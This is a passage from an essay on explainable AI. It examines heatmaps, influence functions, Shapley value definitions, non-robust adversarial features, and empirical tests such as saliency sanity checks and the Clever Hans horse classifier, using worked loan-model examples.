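Zednik's main example of a method that answers why-questions is the heatmap. At minimum, a heatmap adds detail about f by showing which parts of the input the output depended on. With this alone, an operator who gets an absurd risk value can check the highest-scoring entries first, and a developer can find pixels at the edge of an image that the network doesn't need.

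To answer a why-question, someone must also recognise what the marked pixels depict. Zednik discusses heatmaps for a network that classifies handwritten digits. In one, the marked pixels look like a 2, and he takes this to show that the network answered "2" because the image shows a 2. The heatmap also indicates that the network does what its developers wanted.

The digit is a weak test, though. The ink already has the shape of a 2, so a method that simply marked the ink would produce a similar picture. The explanation would be more informative if the image contained several things the network might be responding to.

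Zednik's other example has this feature. A network learns to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs very accurately, but it does so by recognising the weather, because all the friendly tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the enemy tanks under cloud. Zednik calls the story well known but probably apocryphal. He expects that a heatmap would have marked the clouds instead of the tanks, which would have alerted the officers who decide whether to fire, and perhaps a war crimes court afterwards. Since the network may never have existed, his prediction illustrates how a heatmap could answer a why-question but isn't evidence that heatmaps do so reliably.

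The story also shows that looking at the environment is not enough. In the training photographs, the type of tank and the weather both correlated perfectly with the tank's side. Someone who studied only the photographs would probably have assumed that the network used the type of tank. Finding out which of the two regularities f corresponds to requires examining the network, or at least its outputs. Bechtel and Shagrir similarly criticize Marr for being too optimistic that looking at the environment would reveal what a system computes.

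Weather was correlated with allegiance in the photographs but not on the battlefield. If half of all tanks are hostile and half of all days are cloudy, and the two are unrelated, a network that detects clouds will be right half the time, no better than chance. One therefore has to distinguish the *learning environment*, the data and feedback from which a model was trained, from the setting in which people use it. Zednik allows an answer to a why-question to cite either, but for the tank network they give different results. The learning environment explains why the network responds to clouds. The battlefield contains no regularity that would make responding to clouds appropriate, so the only answer to Shagrir's kind of why-question there is that the network is unsuitable for the job.

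Marr had less need for this distinction because the surfaces our ancestors saw were about as smooth as the ones we see. But a machine-learned model can move from its training environment to a different one within hours.

### Is the environment part of the explanation?

Two objections to this reading of Marr would also weaken Zednik's case. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that Marr's computational level is purely mathematical. Shagrir and Bechtel discuss her view using Marr's theory of how we see edges. In that theory, the retina smooths the image and takes its second derivative, and the points where the result crosses zero mark the steepest changes in brightness. Egan thinks this calculation explains how the visual system detects edges, and that it would be the same calculation if the numbers stood for something other than light intensities. On her view, describing what the numbers represent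 is a gloss that connects the mathematics to the everyday question we started from.

The same analysis applies to the loan model. A vault that opens only when two people turn their keys also computes x1 times x2, so the mathematics alone doesn't distinguish it from a lending policy. For the digit, Egan's view implies that how the output depends on certain pixel values is the explanation, and "It looks like a 2" is a helpful comment on it. A heatmap in which nobody recognised anything would then explain the output just as well, though fewer people would find it useful.

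Shagrir and Bechtel agree that the computational level specifies a mathematical function, and that what the cells represent may be no more than a gloss. But they count facts about the physical environment as part of the explanation. The second derivative is related to edges only because brightness tends to change sharply at the boundaries of objects. Marr wrote of the zero-crossings that "we have no right to call these edges" until we can say why. By the same reasoning, the pixels in a heatmap explain why "2" is a suitable answer only together with a fact about how people write the digit. That fact isn't in the heatmap, so the viewer has to supply it.

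Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver object from the opposite direction. They regard descriptions at the computational and algorithmic levels as sketches of a mechanism, incomplete until someone fills in the missing structural parts. On this view, a heatmap would be a very rough sketch. It implies that something inside the network carries information from the marked pixels to the output, which rules out some mechanisms. Researchers would still have to find out what that something is to complete the explanation, so citing the environment would at best be a first step.

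Shagrir and Bechtel reply that the computational level limits which mechanisms are possible but doesn't describe any of them. It specifies the task and relates it to the world. A complete description of the visual system's parts would show how the brain pairs up the dots, but not why that pairing is the right one. Likewise, a complete account of the tank network's internal variables would not show that the enemy tanks had been photographed on a cloudy day.

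I think this reply rebuts the claim that a computational explanation is only an unfinished mechanistic one, but it doesn't show that we can do without the mechanism. Shagrir and Bechtel present the two kinds of explanation as complementary and add that research on a mechanism often changes scientists' view of the task. The discovery of two separate visual pathways in the brain, for example, showed that "vision" covered at least two tasks.

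In an earlier handbook chapter, *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, Zednik reserved the word "explanation" for an account that covers all three of Marr's levels, and said that the computational level was "by no means sufficient" for explaining a system mechanistically. His later article on machine learning is less strict, and counts a system as transparent to a person who has the knowledge their role requires. The two positions are consistent if the chapter describes what scientists need to understand a system completely, and the article describes what a particular person needs for a particular purpose. But it follows that an applicant can have a satisfactory explanation of a model that nobody understands completely.

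### Tracing an output to the training data

If the learning environment helps explain a model, it would help to know which parts mattered. *Training-data attribution* scores each training example by its effect on a particular output. These methods can be used to explain an output by the examples the model learned from, rather than by the input it has just received, as with heatmaps and SHAP values.

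The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare the outputs. Doing this for every example would mean training the model millions of times, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*. Suppose we give one training example, z, a little extra weight ε in the average loss and let training find the new best weights. Any quantity M that depends on the trained model, such as the score of one applicant, then changes by roughly ε times

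I(z) = −∇M(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here θ* is the weights after training. The last factor, ∇L(z, θ*), is the slope of the loss on example z and gives the direction in which that example pulls the weights. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss over all the training data. Its inverse converts the pull into a movement of the weights, which is large where the average loss curves gently and small where it curves steeply. The first factor converts this movement into a change in M. *Understanding AI from the Inside* derives the formula from the fact that the slope of the average loss is zero at its minimum, both before and after the weights move.

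The loan model is small enough to work this out by hand. Suppose the bank trained it on 1,000 past applicants, 250 of each kind, and M is the score of the man with a low income and no past default. His score is 1/3, and he needs more than 1/2. H has 1 on its diagonal and 1/2 elsewhere, which gives these influences for each past case:

| Past applicant | The bank's decision | Influence on the man's score |
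|---|---|---|
| High income, no default | Approved | +4/9 |
| High income, past default | Refused | +4/9 |
| Low income, no default | Refused | −8/9 |
| Low income, past default | Refused | 0 |

The first and third rows are as expected. The second is more surprising, because these people have nothing in common with the man and the bank refused them too. But their refusals lower the weight on income, so the weight on a clean record has to rise to keep the scores of approved applicants close to 1, and this helps him.

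Removing an example means setting ε to −1/1,000. If we remove one refusal of a person like him, the formula predicts that his score will rise by 0.00089, and retraining the model gives the same figure. If we remove all 250, the formula predicts a score of 5/9, but the retrained model no longer uses income and gives him a score of 1. Either score means approval, so the group of refusals accounts for the man's refusal, but no single past case does. The formula is accurate for removing one case, but its prediction is much too low for removing the whole group.

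The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that H has an inverse, but neither is usually true of large neural networks. Their H is also far too big to compute, so researchers approximate it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the sentences from which a language model learned something. They trained one model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and without many that mentioned only one. They then looked at facts that only the first model had learned. Among the ten most influential sentences for such a fact, only 19% mentioned both parts, while 66% mentioned just one. Influence functions did better on some points of grammar. For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained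 the same construction.

The scores may still have been right, since a model may learn from sentences that nobody would think of citing. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 points of grammar. For each one, they left in the sentences that contained the construction, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring of the rest (about 2.5% of the training text), and trained the model again. Its accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This happened for all 15 points of grammar and in all five models. At least in these small models, then, the high-scoring sentences did affect accuracy as a group.

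Results for larger models are less encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers reweighted or removed data. Different methods can also give conflicting results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claims about the data. A company might do this to deny relying on someone's book.

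### Does the training data explain a single output?

Suppose the tank network labels a photograph "enemy", and someone explains that the enemy tanks in its training data stood under cloudy skies. This explains why the network responds to clouds, but it explains the label only if we add that this photograph shows clouds. The training history explains f, and f together with the input explains the output.

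Once f is known, the history adds nothing to the second step. A programmer could have set both of the loan model's weights to 1/3 without using any data, and the model would have refused the same people. The data may also not determine f, because the result of training also depends on the starting weights.

A question about a single output usually involves a comparison, and the training data can answer it only for some comparisons. The refused man may want to know why the model turned him down when it approved his neighbour. His income can explain the difference, but the training data can't, because the model learned from the same 1,000 past cases before making both decisions. He may also ask why this bank refused him when another bank, with a similar model, would have accepted him. Since his income is the same at both banks, the explanation has to come from elsewhere, and the training data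 can provide it. This bank turned down 250 people like him in the past, and a model trained without those cases would have given him the loan.

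## Do these explanations describe the model or the world?

When a bank tells a woman that she got a loan because of her income, it moves from a claim about a number on a form to a claim about the money she earns. This step seems trivial because someone labelled the column "income" in advance. It is harder to justify when several facts about applicants always occur together, and harder still when the inputs are pixels, which have no labels.

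### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose another bank records whether an applicant has a high income (x1 = 1) and whether they own a home (x2 = 1). Half of its applicants have both and the other half have neither, so the two values always match. The bank's model uses only income, so f(x1, x2) = x1. It approves a woman who has a high income and owns a home. How much did each feature contribute to the approval?

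Shapley values depend on v(S), the expected output when one knows only the features in the set S, and there are two common ways to define it:

interventional: v(S) = E[f(xS, XR)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]

E stands for an average and R for the remaining features. Both versions keep the woman's own values for the features in S. The interventional version fills in the rest with values from all applicants, while the conditional version takes them only from applicants who share her values for the features in S.

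| What one knows | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Her income | 1 | 1 |
| Her home | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. The interventional calculation sets x2 to 1 and draws x1 from all applicants, half of whom have high incomes. The conditional calculation uses only home owners, all of whom the model approves. Averaging over the two possible orders gives interventional Shapley values of 0.5 for income and 0 for the home, and conditional values of 0.25 for each.

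Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between her output and the average. The interventional pair measures how much the output changes when someone changes an entry on the form, and changing x2 has no effect on it. The conditional pair instead measures how much learning a fact about an applicant changes what we should expect the model to decide. Anyone who learns that she owns a home can predict the approval with certainty, just as if they had learned her income.

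Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions agree only when the inputs are independent. Income and past defaults were independent at the first bank, so the choice of definition made no difference there.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee's theory of SHAP uses conditional expectations, which Kernel SHAP approximates with interventional ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that interventional expectations are the correct choice and that the theory was wrong to use conditional ones. The example above is theirs, apart from the bank, and they use it to argue that an input the model ignores should get no credit.

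They distinguish an object's true features from the inputs given to the algorithm. Only the inputs cause the output, so one can calculate interventional values without knowing how income and home ownership affect each other in real life.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on smartphone sensor data. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. They defined an input's true contribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The interventional values came closer to this than the conditional ones did. But for a linear model, that formula is the interventional Shapley value, so the test could hardly have favoured the conditional version.

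Interventional values also have a drawback. To calculate them for the second bank, we have to run the model on an applicant with a high income and no home, and no such applicant exists. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives teenage grandmothers as an example of such impossible cases. These cases are harmless when the model is a short formula, but a large network may behave erratically on combinations that never occurred in its training data, and an attribution that averages over them will include this behavior.

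Conditional values avoid impossible applicants, but they can't always show which input a model uses. A model that reads only home ownership, f = x2, makes the same decision as the bank's model for every real applicant. Its interventional values are 0 and 0.5, the reverse of those for the bank's model, but its conditional values are the same, 0.25 and 0.25. Conditional values for the tank photographs would have given the type of tank as much credit as the clouds, so they wouldn't have revealed the problem.

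In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued that interventional values are the right choice for being true to the model and conditional values for being true to the data, so neither version is right in general.

Their example of the first purpose is also a loan model, which they trained on data from a lending website to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and changed as many as ten of them to the average value, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. The conditional ranking spread credit over correlated features, including some the model barely used, and changing those had little effect on the prediction.

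For the second purpose, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep only a few inputs from any correlated group. Conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 genes than interventional ones did, because they also assigned credit to genes that the model had dropped while keeping a closely correlated one.

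A different model could give similar results. Chen and colleagues trained an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated inputs, and found that interventional values did about as well for it as conditional values had for the Lasso. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. A biologist who wants a list of candidate genes may therefore do better to choose a suitable model than to change the definition of an explanation.

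Conditional values can even give credit to a variable that isn't an input. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They found that body mass index got credit because it correlates with those inputs, and they suggest using such values to detect bias. The admissions program at St George's did not receive applicants' ethnicity, but someone who had that data could have calculated a conditional value for it. A high value would have been a reason to investigate, but not proof of discrimination, since anything that correlates with the inputs can get credit.

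Neither version measures the effect of changing a fact about someone's life. Suppose the second bank's model uses only home ownership, and people with high incomes buy homes because they can afford to. Changing the income entry on a form wouldn't affect the model's output, but a real rise in income would lead the applicant to buy a home and then get the loan. *Rational Shapley Values* describes a third definition, which it calls "interventional", that counts such effects. In this example, that definition gives 0.25 to income and 0.25 to home ownership. For the model that uses only income, it gives 0.5 to income and 0 to home ownership, because giving people houses wouldn't raise their incomes.

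This third definition requires a causal model of the world, which the machine-learned model does not provide. *Null importance* (2026) similarly separates a feature's causal influence from its statistical association with an outcome and from its usefulness for prediction. According to Karimi, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about causes in society, while a question about feature weights is about causes in the model.

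Janzing and colleagues have the better case if the goal is to learn which inputs a model uses. A conditional value describes the model and a population together, so it can change when different people apply, even if the model's output for each person stays the same. Interventional values also depend on the population, which supplies the average used for comparison, but they are always zero for an input that the model ignores.

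### What do the highlighted pixels show?

A bank at least knows what the columns in its data stand for, while the viewer of a heatmap has to decide what the marked pixels depict. If they cover a dog's head, the network may be responding to the ears, the texture of the fur, or something in those pixels that people can't see.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs do contain useful patterns of the last kind. They define a feature as any function g that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if E[y g(x)] is above zero, meaning it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *robust* if this remains true after someone makes the most damaging small change to every image. A faint pattern spread over thousands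 of pixels could be useful without being robust, because slightly shifting each pixel would reverse it.

To test whether such features are enough to classify images, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a new class at random, altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned the image to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat", though people would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

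| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new class for every image of a kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because in that version every dog might be labeled "horse", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call dogs horses and get almost everything wrong. The network was right more than four times as often as chance, so it must have learned from something in the altered pixels that also occurs in ordinary pictures of horses.

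Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, people can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to them and faithful to the model. They also warn that methods designed to produce tidier heatmaps may hide features the model uses. The accuracies they report don't show how much an ordinary network relies on non-robust features when it also has ones people can see. But tiny alterations to these features do change an ordinary network's answer, so its output must depend on them to some extent.

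Non-robust features can also mislead networks on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of such test photographs on which networks trained to resist small changes do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to these features.

### Real patterns or artefacts?

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner considers whether a pattern that a network responds to but people can't see is part of the world. He reports an objection by Eric Wallace to the mislabelled-image experiment. The new labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so the second network may have picked up what the first had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only non-robust features could have carried the information.

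Researchers had mostly treated non-robust features either as noise or as real patterns in the data. Buckner adds that some may instead be *artefacts*, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A listener who didn't know about the Doppler effect would wrongly conclude that the horn itself had changed, but one who did could use the drop to work out the train's speed.

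An artefact can therefore be useful for prediction. Buckner's closest parallel to a network is the Gibbs phenomenon. If you approximate a signal that has a jump by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. In a heartbeat recording, it might help someone time the beats but lead to serious mistakes in setting a pacemaker's voltage.

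However, a pattern can be real, rather than an artefact, even if people can't see it. Many animals have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, so they can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that are invisible to us.

Buckner suggests applying many different learning methods to the same data, because a feature that turns up with all of them is less likely to be an artefact of one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) effectively did this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made some sets of images with only robust features and others with only non-robust ones. They then used ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches of an image. On CIFAR-10, the robust images gave at least 79% of the accuracy of natural images with every method, while the non-robust images gave as little as 31%.

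Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning. However, they extracted the features from networks trained with labels, and networks trained in other ways may have invisible features of their own. The robust features also came from networks trained with labels, but they did transfer, so the difference between the two kinds still needs an explanation.

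In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns peculiar to a single network. They trained four more copies of a network from different starting weights and checked whether images altered to fool the original also changed the copies' outputs. When the alterations were very small, many images fooled only the original because they relied on quirks of its weights. With larger alterations, most images affected the copies too, which suggests that the alterations had changed features in the data that all five networks had learned. The five networks had the same design and training, though, so the shared response could still be an artefact of that design.

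Some of these features may also be easier to name than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small patterns that occur together with visible ones, while others come from accidents in the dataset. If a network detects a faint pattern that always accompanies a dog's ears, the explanation "It responds to the ears" is false, but it will usually predict the network's output correctly. The prediction will fail when someone alters the pattern and leaves the ears alone.

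Training a network to resist small changes in its input can make its saliency maps more readable. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), the map for such a network follows the anatomy in a scan more closely than the map for an ordinary network. A doctor might prefer the first map, but it doesn't explain the ordinary network. Changing the model may also reduce its accuracy. Buckner notes that networks that learned from images with only robust features were less accurate on ordinary photographs.

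### Explaining a model to learn about nature

A bank explains its model to understand the bank's decisions, but a scientist may have no interest in the model and explain it to learn about a disease or the climate. For the scientist, it matters a great deal whether a feature is an artefact.

Sullivan (2019), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to learning about a phenomenon from a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the two, rather than the model's complexity or opacity. Suppose a network recognises skin cancer in photographs, and a heatmap marks the edges of the moles. If doctors already have evidence that cancerous moles tend to have irregular edges, the heatmap fits into an established explanation. Without that evidence, it provides only a hypothesis. On Sullivan's view, as Jensen (2026) summarises it in *Uncertainties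 about Link Uncertainty*, a model with an uncertain link can show only how a phenomenon might come about.

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan later compared machine-learned models with the highly simplified "toy" models that scientists use in other fields. Toy models can teach us about a phenomenon even though they don't resemble it. An opaque network might do the same, if scientists have independent reasons to trust the connection between the network and the phenomenon.

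But it is hard to reduce link uncertainty while knowing nothing about the model. Years of research on tanks would not have connected the tank network to tanks, because it responded to clouds. To establish the link, scientists need a true explanation of the network's behavior, but not a full account of its internals. Sullivan adds, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that when errors would have serious consequences, scientists need both stronger outside evidence for a model and a more transparent model.

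*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) is about the step from analysing a model to learning about the phenomenon. For one kind of question, basic probability shows when that step is valid. Let Y be the outcome in the world, such as whether someone repays a loan (1 or 0). If a model minimises the squared loss perfectly, its output for each input is the average outcome among such cases, f(x) = E[Y | X = x]. Putting this into the conditional definition of v(S) gives

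E[f(X) | XS = xS] = E[Y | XS = xS]

The model no longer appears on the right-hand side. A perfect model's conditional Shapley values therefore depend only on the data, and every perfect model has the same ones. If the second bank's model predicted repayment perfectly in this sense, the Shapley value for home ownership would reflect how much more often home owners repay, even though the model never uses that input.

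Real models are not perfect, so this works only under certain conditions. The model's predictions have to be close to the true average for the cases in question, and a good score on the whole test set doesn't guarantee that for rare cases. The calculation has to use combinations of inputs that occur in reality, since nobody has checked the model on the others. The data also have to represent the phenomenon, which the photographs of tanks did not. Even then, the result is only an association. Home owners repay more often, but that doesn't mean giving someone a house would make them more likely to repay.

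### A test with known equations

Scientists can rarely check an attribution against the truth about nature. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, could do so because they chose a system whose equations they knew. Lorenz-63 is a much simplified model of convection in a fluid, with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

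Over time the values trace a butterfly-shaped path with two lobes. A small change in the starting point usually makes little difference within a lobe, but near the centre it can determine which lobe the path enters next.

Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to predict the three values 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions accounted for 99.99% of the variation in those values. They explained its forecasts with seven methods, including saliency, three versions of relevance propagation, and Shapley values. They then used the equations alone to calculate the result each type of method should have given if the network had learned the true dynamics.

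The methods needed three different references because they measure different things. Saliency gives a slope, relevance propagation roughly multiplies that slope by the input's own value, and Shapley values compare the input with a baseline. The signed scores from saliency and relevance propagation were almost uncorrelated. Within the two attribution groups, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the group's own reference, except for one version of relevance propagation. They correlated at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other group's reference. A scientist who compared a method with the wrong reference would conclude that a good network had learned incorrect physics.

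The network's forecasts were worst near the centre, where small errors grow quickly. Yet for six of the seven methods, the explanations matched the physics best there and worst inside the lobes, where the forecasts were most accurate. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly in the lobes, so a network can forecast well there even if it has the wrong sensitivities. In the same way, the two models at the second bank agree about every real applicant but depend on different inputs.

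Higgs and colleagues say that explanations can be least reliable where the forecasts are best. This wording is misleading for saliency, because a saliency score is the exact slope of the network's output with respect to its input. If that slope differs from the one in the physical equations, the network departs from the physics, and the score accurately describes the model but not the world.

Higgs and colleagues review similar comparisons that meteorologists have made for real weather. In both an AI weather model and a physics-based one, the strengthening of the storm Xynthia depended on the same narrow band of moisture. In another study, the AI model GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten. Physical models are approximations, so agreement with them is strong evidence but not proof. A bank can't make this kind of comparison because it has no equations for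 who repays a loan.

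## How do input-based explanations fare when tested?

Researchers can test whether an explanation is true of a model without having equations for the world. They can train a model to rely on a feature they chose and check whether the explanation mentions it, or change the part of the input that an explanation cites and see how the output changes. They can also show people explanations and measure what they learn.

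An input-based explanation can do badly in a test because it is false of the model, because it is true but answers a different question from the one asked, or because the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. A better method would correct a false explanation, but it wouldn't help a reader who misunderstands a true one.

### The horse classifier

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to test object recognition. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the statistics of small patches and adds up the evidence with a linear function. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a model ranks photographs with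 an object above those without it. Across all 20 kinds of object, the network scored 72.12 and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99. For horses the two were almost level, at 81.60 and 80.45.

Relevance propagation showed that the two models recognised horses differently. The network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider. For some photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps mainly marked the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The test photographs had them too, so the classifier's good score did not reveal its reliance on them.

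Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a picture of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". These tests are stronger evidence than the heatmap, and anyone who can query the model could run them. But they used the heatmap to choose which of countless possible edits to try.

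Researchers call this kind of behavior a Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' facial expressions. This classifier was real, whereas the tank network that recognised clouds may never have existed. A heatmap exposed the classifier's problem, as Zednik expected.

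The neural network also had a shortcut, but this time people missed it at first. The researchers had padded the edges of the photographs to make them square. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network used it to identify them. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, but they didn't suspect the padding and overlooked the evidence there. They found the shortcut only after they shrank the heatmaps to small grids and used an algorithm to group similar ones. Changing the padding then had a strong effect on the network's output.

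### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap may have little to do with the network, even if it convincingly traces the outline of a horse. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and erased what it had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting near the output. They recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. A heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal.

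The explanations from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which works like a saliency map but discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed the test because its picture of a bird stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. A combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM also failed.

A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels until the networks got more than 95% of those labels right. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

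A heatmap that stays the same whatever the network has learned can't explain what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a heatmap may conclude that the network recognised the bird, when the outline comes mainly from the photograph.

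Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it, and integrated gradients does something similar. As the weights became random, the signs of the scores soon lost any relation to the original ones, but the outline of the bird remained visible. The loan model shows why the outline remained. The refused man's inputs are x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, so multiplying inputs by slopes gives 0 × w1 for his income and 1 × w2 for his record. His income gets a score of zero whatever weight the model gives it. Similarly, in a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so only the digit can show up in the heatmap.

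Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that leaves the slopes unmodified responds to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures. It marked the object that mattered and gave a visibly different heatmap for a random network, so it can reveal something about what a network has learned. But when a photograph has only one prominent object, a viewer can't tell whether the heatmap reflects the network or just the photograph.

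Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model and took the large change in the heatmaps to suggest that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, because a program that used the weights only to generate random noise would also pass, drawing a completely different picture each time the weights changed. Anyone using the test also has to assume that nobody has manipulated the heatmaps. Sarpong and Commey note that people can do this almost at will while hardly changing a model's outputs.

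### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

The copyright tag was visible in the photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined, but an engineer checking a medical model may not be able to see the misleading cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations reveal such a cue to someone who doesn't already suspect it.

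The researchers deliberately built faulty models. For a model that estimated a patient's age group from a hand X-ray, they pasted a hospital tag, "MGH", onto every training image of a child before puberty. To check that the model relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays the model had put in other groups and counted how often its answer changed to "pre-puberty". They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. They also used knee X-rays and dog photographs, as well as two other cues, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

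They compared heatmaps with an index of visual similarity. On this index, 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. The results for the tag on the hand X-rays were:

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on a tagged X-ray, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
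| Normal model on a tagged X-ray, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal models on an X-ray without a tag | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the picture contained the tag and the model relied on it, all the methods marked the tag fairly well. Guided backpropagation did best despite having failed the scrambling test, which makes sense because it outlines anything with sharp edges, including a tag.

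But the heatmaps also tended to mark the tag when the model didn't rely on it, which could lead an engineer to reject a sound model. Some of these heatmaps may still have been correct, because a tag can shift a model's score slightly without changing its answer, and the researchers counted only changed answers.

On X-rays without a tag, guided backpropagation produced very similar heatmaps for the faulty and the normal model. The other methods produced different heatmaps for the two models, so the fault may have been detectable despite the low numbers. But a heatmap can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture, and an engineer with only one model has no second heatmap for comparison. Even if a heatmap correctly explains the output for one X-ray, it doesn't show what the model would do with others, which is what the engineer wants to know.

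The blurred background was harder still. All the methods struggled to reveal it even when the researchers knew it was there.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more favourable, concluding that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. But it also compares explanations of faulty models with explanations of sound ones, so it measures whether there is a detectable difference between them. A person who sees only the faulty model might not notice anything.

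Adebayo and colleagues tested people as well. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they were to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. The scale went from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible misleading cues and did not warn the other. These were the median ratings for faulty models:

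| What participants saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had received a warning and saw scores for named concepts tended to reject the faulty model. The scores came from TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that someone specifies in advance, such as the tag, so it is unlikely to find a cue that nobody has thought of.

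The explanations still had some use for participants who hadn't been warned. They lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, while the median for a normal model stayed at 4 with heatmaps. People who saw heatmaps became more doubtful about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it.

### Why methods disagree

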